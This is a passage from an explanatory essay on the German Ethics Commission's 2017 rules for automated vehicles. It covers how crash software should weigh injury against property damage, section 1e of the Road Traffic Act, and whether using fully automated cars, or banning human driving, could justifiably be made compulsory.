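The same problem affects property. A driverless delivery van with nobody on board might have to choose between crashing into an unoccupied parked lorry carrying machines worth two million euros and swerving onto a verge, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of bruising someone. If people always take priority over property, the van must hit the lorry. That amounts to paying 200 billion euros for each bruise avoided, and spending the same money on making dangerous crossings safer would prevent far more and far worse injuries.

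A defender of rule 7 could reply that a remote possibility is not yet an injury the car can prevent. This reading is reasonable, but it requires a threshold below which risks are ignored, and ignored risks add up. If a fleet ignores every risk of injury up to 1 in 100,000 and makes ten million manoeuvres at that level of risk, it will injure about 100 people.

A strict order of priority can also make a car drive dangerously. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a proposed system that gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. A car using this system might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, even when braking would lead to a slow and much milder collision.

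Goodall prefers risk management, which multiplies the severity of each possible outcome by its probability. One of his examples comes from a Google patent, in which a car waiting behind a truck could change lanes to see the traffic light. In the patent's illustrative figures, hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, while losing a useful camera view has a severity of 10 and a probability of 10%. Each gives a penalty of 1. A car could never change lanes without making such comparisons, although it is unsettling that a pedestrian and a camera view get the same score.

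A vehicle that gave human life strict priority could not choose a speed either because, as Goodall points out, every position in a lane and every following distance carries some risk of a crash. He cites US government figures from 2015 that value a prevented death at 9.4 million dollars and an hour of travel time at 13.30 dollars, which makes one life equal to about 707,000 hours of travel. These figures are for setting priorities among safety measures and do not give anyone the right to kill someone by paying that sum. Still, any speed limit above walking pace accepts some risk to life in return for shorter travel times. The commission accepted this trade-off in ordinary driving when it limited rule 5 to what is "practically possible". Strict priority would then have to begin when an emergency does, but a computer that constantly recalculates small risks has no sharp boundary between an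 emergency and ordinary driving.

The trade-off begins earlier, when the car interprets its camera images. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, explain that image-recognition software produces probabilities, such as a 60% chance of empty street and a 40% chance of a dog. The usual method picks the more likely answer, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. They examine an alternative that assigns a severity to each mistake and picks the answer with the lowest expected severity.

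Suppose that overlooking a person is r times as bad as braking unnecessarily. The car should then treat an object as a person whenever the probability that it is one exceeds 1/(1 + r). If r is 1, the threshold is 50%. If r is 999, it is 0.1%. Absolute priority for people makes r infinite, so the car must brake if there is any chance that an object is a person. Chan and colleagues conclude that a very strong preference for people conflicts with practicability, and that an impracticable car would never be introduced and so could not deliver the reduction in harm that rule 2 demands. If absolute priority kept the car off the road in this way, people would be less safe.

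A high but finite weight on injury avoids most of these difficulties. It gives the same choice as strict priority whenever injury is likely, but allows an exception when the risk is remote and the damage enormous. It also fits the word "balancing" in rule 7 and the German "grundsätzlich", though not the English "always". Goodall suggests a variant in which the value of a life rises more steeply as death becomes more likely, much as people spend almost without limit to rescue trapped miners. This variant has a serious drawback for a large fleet, because ten thousand manoeuvres that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone cause one death on average but would count for much less than one certain death.

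Recent work on motion planning uses finite weights too. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) define risk as the expected severity of a collision, and their software balances it against keeping to the planned route and speed. They ran 683 simulated scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a motorway. One version weighed only the risk to its own car, and a second gave equal weight to the risk to others. The second version accepted 7.5 to 8.7% more risk for its own car and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. At one T-junction, the first version turned left ahead of another car, while the second waited.

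These results show that a car can drive considerately without following a strict order of priority. They do not test rule 7, because the software calculates a collision's severity from its energy and does not distinguish injury from property damage.

### When people are on both sides

Rule 7 does not rank one person above another. In rule 8, the commission held that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical doubt. Rule 9 prohibits offsetting victims against one another and distinguishing between them by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The commission relied on the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, a law that had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would reduce them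 to mere instruments.

Even so, under rule 9, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Similarly, before a crash, a program that reduces every road user's risk equally is in the interest of everyone, including those it later harms.

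The analogy depends on the condition "equally", which is hard to satisfy. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car between a truck and a small car moves closer to the small car, presumably because a crash with it would be less severe. Total harm may fall, but the small car's driver bears more of the risk. The software that Tolksdorf and colleagues tested also distributes risk unequally, but it puts the extra risk on its own occupants. That is easier to defend, because rule 9 forbids those who create the risks of mobility to sacrifice people who are not involved. The commission did not require occupants to give up their own lives for others, but accepting a slightly higher risk demands much less of them.

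The commission refused to conclude from the analogy that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them the car can save. Choosing the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people seemed defensible in such cases, but the commission recorded that its discussion was unfinished and called for further study.

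### What the Road Traffic Act adopted

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act turned part of this into law in 2021. The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a Level 4 vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one human life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. According to the Library of Congress's summary (2021), the enacted law kept the priority of human life.

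| Matter | Ethics commission, 2017 | Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Regulation of 2022, section 3(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | Highest priority | Highest priority | Follows section 1e |
| Injury short of death | Before animals and property | Not named | Not named |
| Animals | Below people, above simple property damage | Not named | Vehicle must detect them; no rank |
| Number of victims | No offsetting; general reduction of injuries may be justifiable | Not named | Not named |
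| Personal features | No distinctions | No weighting | Follows section 1e |

The regulation requires the vehicle to weigh the risks to "all affected legal interests" and brake or swerve based on them. This is closer to risk management than to a strict order of priority. The regulation includes animals again, but manufacturers cannot tell from it whether a dog takes priority over a parked car.

In *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, Kriebitz, Max and former commission member Lütge (2022) criticise the act for being less detailed on unavoidable crashes than the ethics report. They object that it does not define personal features and leaves open whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than someone obeying the rules. They think it plausible that the act forbids offsetting lives, as the commission did, but they want lawmakers to settle the point because companies lack the moral legitimacy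 to do so. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* aptly calls the act's treatment of such cases "(non-)regulation".

Kriebitz and colleagues concede that these dilemmas are not urgent while the vehicles run only in small areas. The act's omission of non-fatal injury will matter more often, since most crashes that hurt people do not kill them. A court would very probably rank preventing injury above preventing property damage, because the act requires the system to consider the importance of each interest and the Basic Law protects physical integrity alongside life. But the act expressly prioritizes only life, although the government had promised in 2017 to make the priority of personal injury over property damage binding. For now, manufacturers largely decide how much weight to give a small risk of injury. The KBA can check that decision because the Bundesministerium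 für Digitales und Verkehr's regulation requires manufacturers to give it access to their software and algorithms on request.

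## Whether using fully automated cars could be made compulsory

Under Rule 6, introducing highly automated systems, especially ones that prevent collisions automatically, may be "socially and ethically mandated" if they can reduce harm. But requiring people by law to use fully automated systems is "ethically questionable" if it makes them submit to technological imperatives. The same applies to making the systems practically unavoidable, which can happen without any law.

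These two statements are compatible, because introducing a technology is different from forcing people to use it. Parliament could approve automated cars, subsidise them and make manufacturers fit automatic braking, and everyone would still be free to drive themselves. Use becomes compulsory when the law requires people to let the car drive.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving expressed doubt about making the use of fully automated cars compulsory, but did not rule it out. In rule 6 it called compulsory use "questionable" (*bedenklich* in German), a milder term than the "strictly prohibited" of rule 9. It also attached a condition, which it explained only briefly as a ban on degrading a person to a "mere network element". Its discussion of central traffic control suggests what it feared. A car can find its way with its own sensors and stored data, or a central system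 can direct all cars and potentially record every journey. The commission wrote that greater safety and convenience would not justify the loss of freedom if people could no longer travel unobserved. A duty to ride in a car that goes wherever its passengers choose and reports to nobody would therefore be less questionable than a duty to join a centrally controlled network.

The federal government dropped the condition in its action plan of August 2017 and promised that nobody may be forced to use automated driving systems. The promise covers all automated driving, not only full automation, but it appears in a passage on winning public acceptance, and an action plan does not bind later parliaments. Di Fabio, the commission's chair, was nearly as firm in a Volkswagen interview quoted in CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). He went further than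 Rule 6 on two points, saying that the state must promote technology that makes accidents significantly rarer, and that it must not leave citizens no choice but to entrust themselves to that technology.

### The commission's argument

The commission's reasons are spread over several short passages. Put together, they form this argument:

1. People who take responsibility for their actions are free to use a technology, and equally free not to use it.
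2. Compulsory automation would severely restrict people's personal development, including their enjoyment of driving.
3. No ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, so a democratic process has to weigh the two and respect basic rights.
4. A general gain in safety therefore cannot "solely" justify compulsory use.

The word "solely" would allow compulsion if there were further reasons for it. The commission did not specify any, but plausible ones are a particular danger to children near schools, or an automated alternative that everyone can afford.

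The first premise is most convincing when a refusal affects mainly the person who refuses. Someone who does without a smartphone bears most of the inconvenience, but refusing an automated car also affects the safety of others on the road, such as cyclists. The commission recognised this in rule 4, which calls for balancing maximum freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others. Yet its examples of unreasonable choices that autonomy protects include an aggressive driving style, which endangers other people as well as the driver.

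On the second premise, *Driving Into the Future* (2020) describes the satisfaction of controlling one's own course on the open road, and also mentions taxi and lorry drivers. Their livelihoods matter more than enjoyment, although automation threatens them even if it is not compulsory. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* (2020), Kranak tries and fails to derive a right to drive from freedom of movement. Kranak then defends such a right by its consequences, but finds that the harm to others limits it to non-public roads. If manual driving were banned on public roads, driving on a private circuit would be a poor substitute for driving through the Black Forest, but it would preserve the skill and some of the pleasure.

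German constitutional law similarly protects hobbies but allows limits on them. In 1989 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the general freedom of action in Article 2(1) of the Basic Law covers even riding a horse in the forest, but it upheld a law confining riders to marked paths. Driving for pleasure would presumably have the same protection and be open to the same kind of limit.

The third premise is hard to dispute, as speed limits show. But no rule always puts freedom before safety either. Under the premise, lawmakers must weigh the two, and if automated cars became ten times as safe as human drivers, the gain in safety could justify making their use compulsory.

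### Warnings, commands and lost skills

The commission welcomed systems that warn a tired driver. It was more critical of systems that the driver has to obey, such as a car that will not start until the driver has taken the required break. It first suggested that lawmakers might have to weigh such cases, but then concluded that these commands are incompatible with human autonomy, which would leave lawmakers with nothing to weigh.

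It supported this conclusion with a comparison from nursing. A robot may lay out a patient's medicine but must not force the patient to take it, and people must likewise be free to decide whether to drive when tired. The comparison fails because a patient who refuses medicine usually harms nobody else, whereas a driver who falls asleep may kill a family in another car. German criminal law already punishes people who endanger others by driving when too exhausted to do so safely. A car that would not start would enforce a duty the driver already has. It could make mistakes, or strand someone who has to get an injured child to hospital, but an emergency override would deal with that.

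The commission also asked whether drivers might have an ethical duty not to take over from a safer machine, and left the question open. *AI4People* (Lütge, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), a set of guidelines whose first author had sat on the commission, gives a more definite answer. It would let the driver override a car up to Level 3 at any time. At Level 4 the driver could do so, perhaps after a delay, only if this did not undermine the car's safety mechanisms. A Level 5 car would need no override, partly because its passengers may be out of practice or unable to drive. Limiting the override does not amount to compulsory use when someone has chosen to board the car, but it comes close if every car on sale works that way.

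The commission also worried that lack of practice would make people irreversibly dependent on technology. People who no longer drive lose the ability, so a right to take the wheel is then worth little to them. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (Sparrow and Howard, 2017) predicts the same loss of skill but concludes that manufacturers should build cars that never need a human driver. The loss would occur even if everyone switched voluntarily, so it is not an argument against compulsion in particular. But it makes compulsion riskier, because a country that had stopped teaching people to drive could not quickly reverse the decision after a large cyberattack on its cars.

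### Should human driving become illegal?

In 2015 Elon Musk predicted a ban on human drivers, saying "You can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine" (Responsible Intelligent Systems, *Should we expect a ban on human drivers?*, 2015). The prediction alarmed some motorists. By 2019 the Human Driving Association, which wanted a constitutional right to drive, had 10,000 members (UnHerd, 2019).

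Sparrow and Howard give the philosophical argument for a ban on human driving. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to endanger others who have not consented. The public tolerates the dangers of driving because it needs transport, and it supports laws against drunk driving because the added danger is unnecessary. Once machines drive more safely than people, human driving also adds unnecessary danger, and a sober human driver becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Sparrow and Howard expect the law to follow this reasoning. An injured pedestrian might sue a driver who had switched off a safer system, or sue a manufacturer for offering manual control at all.

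One objection to compulsion is that people impose small, avoidable risks on each other all the time without doing wrong. A single drive to the bakery is very unlikely to kill anyone, but the risk adds up over a lifetime. Germany had about 45 million cars in 2016. If car drivers killed 1,500 people other than themselves that year (an assumed figure, about half of all road deaths), each car had a 1 in 30,000 chance of being involved in such a death. Over fifty years of driving, the chance is about 1 in 600. Automated cars that halved this risk would save 750 of those lives every year. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also reject the idea that the risk is negligible. They argue that people accept such risks only in return for some compensation, and that regular traffic should exclude manual cars once automated ones are significantly safer. They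 also propose a way to accommodate people who love driving.

The comparison with drunk driving has another weakness. If any avoidable extra risk is wrong, each safer generation of software makes it wrong to keep using the previous one. The owner of an automated car twice as safe as a human driver would become a "drunk robot" as soon as a car four times as safe came on the market. Traffic law usually avoids this by setting a minimum standard that older cars can still meet. A ban on human driving therefore needs a reason to set the minimum above what a sober, competent person can achieve. The number of lives saved could be such a reason, but a small improvement in safety could not.

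Mixed traffic may strengthen the case for a ban on manual driving. Sparrow and Howard expect human drivers to learn that automated cars always give way, and to cut in front of them. People also misread automated cars that stop unexpectedly at an amber light. An all-automated fleet would avoid these problems between cars, though pedestrians could still step out and force the cars to brake. Since owners keep their cars for about a decade, Sparrow and Howard think lawmakers will probably begin with new cars, or forbid manual driving in cars that can drive themselves.

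In *Automated cars meet human drivers*, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids suggest that if automated driving proves safer, people should either switch to it or accept extra precautions when they drive themselves, such as technology that limits their speed. This less drastic alternative to a ban on human driving would matter in a German court, because a restriction on freedom is lawful only if no milder measure works equally well. Speed limiters would probably save fewer lives than a ban, so they would not automatically make a ban unlawful. The court would still have to decide whether the additional lives saved justify taking away the choice to drive.

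Turner (2025) argues in *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives* that continuing a significantly harmful practice is wrong if an alternative is affordable, accessible, much less harmful and able to serve the same function. The more harmful the practice, the less closely the alternative has to match it. Turner thinks manual driving could become wrong in this way, but does not infer that it should automatically become illegal. A mandate would be justified only if people were also not switching voluntarily. The argument does not yet support compulsory use in Germany, because Level 4 driving is still at the trial stage there and drivers have no accessible alternative.

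### The comparison with vaccination

When it discussed crash programming, the commission treated compulsory vaccination as in everyone's interest, so it is fair to ask why compulsory automation would be different. Müller and Gogoll connect the two by adapting a thought experiment from philosopher Jason Brennan's libertarian case for mandatory vaccination.

The commission's position is consistent, because a measure can be in everyone's interest without that alone justifying compulsion. A vaccination takes minutes, while compulsory automation would govern people's daily journeys for the rest of their lives. But an injection enters the body, so it isn't obvious which is the greater intrusion.

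A more important difference is that compulsory automation may not benefit everyone. As Sparrow and Howard acknowledge, a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a machine can be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. For example, if nine careful drivers each cause 5 serious crashes over a very long distance and a reckless driver causes 55 over the same distance, the ten cause 100 in total, an average of 10 each. An automated car would cause 8 over that distance. Requiring all ten drivers to switch would reduce the total to 80, while requiring only the reckless driver to switch would reduce it to 53.

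At this level of safety, requiring everyone to use fully automated cars is worse than requiring only dangerous drivers to do so, even if safety is all that matters. Sparrow and Howard reply that engineers will soon make the cars as safe as the best drivers. If they do, the commission could no longer argue that compulsion would leave careful drivers worse off, and would have to base its doubt on the value of being free to drive.

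German vaccination law also suggests a more limited form of compulsion. Since 2020 children have needed a measles vaccination to attend nursery, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this requirement in 2022, partly because it protects people who cannot have the vaccine. The state sets a condition for entering a place where one person's choice endangers others, but does not vaccinate anyone by force. A city could similarly require cars on its streets to be fully automated.

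### Emergency braking, closed city centres and insurance

Under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, all new cars sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have automatic emergency braking and a speed assistant, which warns drivers when they exceed the limit. Drivers can override both systems, and they can switch off the speed assistant until they next start the car. Rule 6's doubt about compulsion does not apply here, because the regulation requires manufacturers to fit equipment and leaves a human in charge of driving. Emergency braking is an example of the automated collision prevention that may be ethically required under rule 6.

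A speed limiter that drivers could not override would be a command in the commission's sense, but rule 6 would not cover it because it would not be full automation. The commission's wider defence of unreasonable choices would be a weak objection to a limiter set to the legal maximum, which would mostly remove a choice that the law already forbids. The commission's example was exceeding the advisory speed, which is 130 km/h on German motorways. Drivers may lawfully do this, although Müller and Gogoll note that they can be liable if excessive speed was a major factor in a crash.

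Closing a city centre to manually driven cars is a harder case. If people can still arrive by tram, by bicycle or on foot, nobody has to use an automated vehicle, and rule 6 does not prohibit the closure. If the buses and trams are driverless too, a healthy visitor can still walk, but a plumber delivering a boiler or a woman who cannot walk far has no practical alternative to automated vehicles. For them the closure creates the inescapability that rule 6 mentions, and the city should exempt them. Closing one district leaves people plenty of choice, but if every large city closed its centre, manual driving could become useless for many people even though no single council had abolished it.

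Insurance can have the same effect without any public decision. Sparrow and Howard expect automated cars to be cheaper to insure, and the price difference to push people out of manual driving even while it remains legal. If a manual driver causes 400 euros of expected damage a year and an automated car causes 80, charging each owner accordingly makes drivers pay for the risk they create, which is not compulsion. There is no obvious reason for the 400 euros to rise as other cars become automated, and it may fall if those cars avoid more collisions. But premiums for manual driving could still rise if careful drivers switched first and left insurers with the reckless ones. Because liability insurance is compulsory in Germany, anyone who could not pay would have to stop driving.

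Rule 6 applies at that point because it covers bringing about "practical" inescapability, whether or not the state is the cause. The commission also warned that apparently voluntary arrangements, such as "pay as you drive" policies, can restrict freedom much as a law does. When an interviewer asked Di Fabio about insurers pricing people out of driving themselves, he thought it possible and said society would have to decide whether to accept this logic or defend driving oneself as a basic right. Parliament could require insurers to offer careful manual drivers a premium based on their own risk, which would keep driving affordable for them without making passengers in automated cars pay for reckless drivers.
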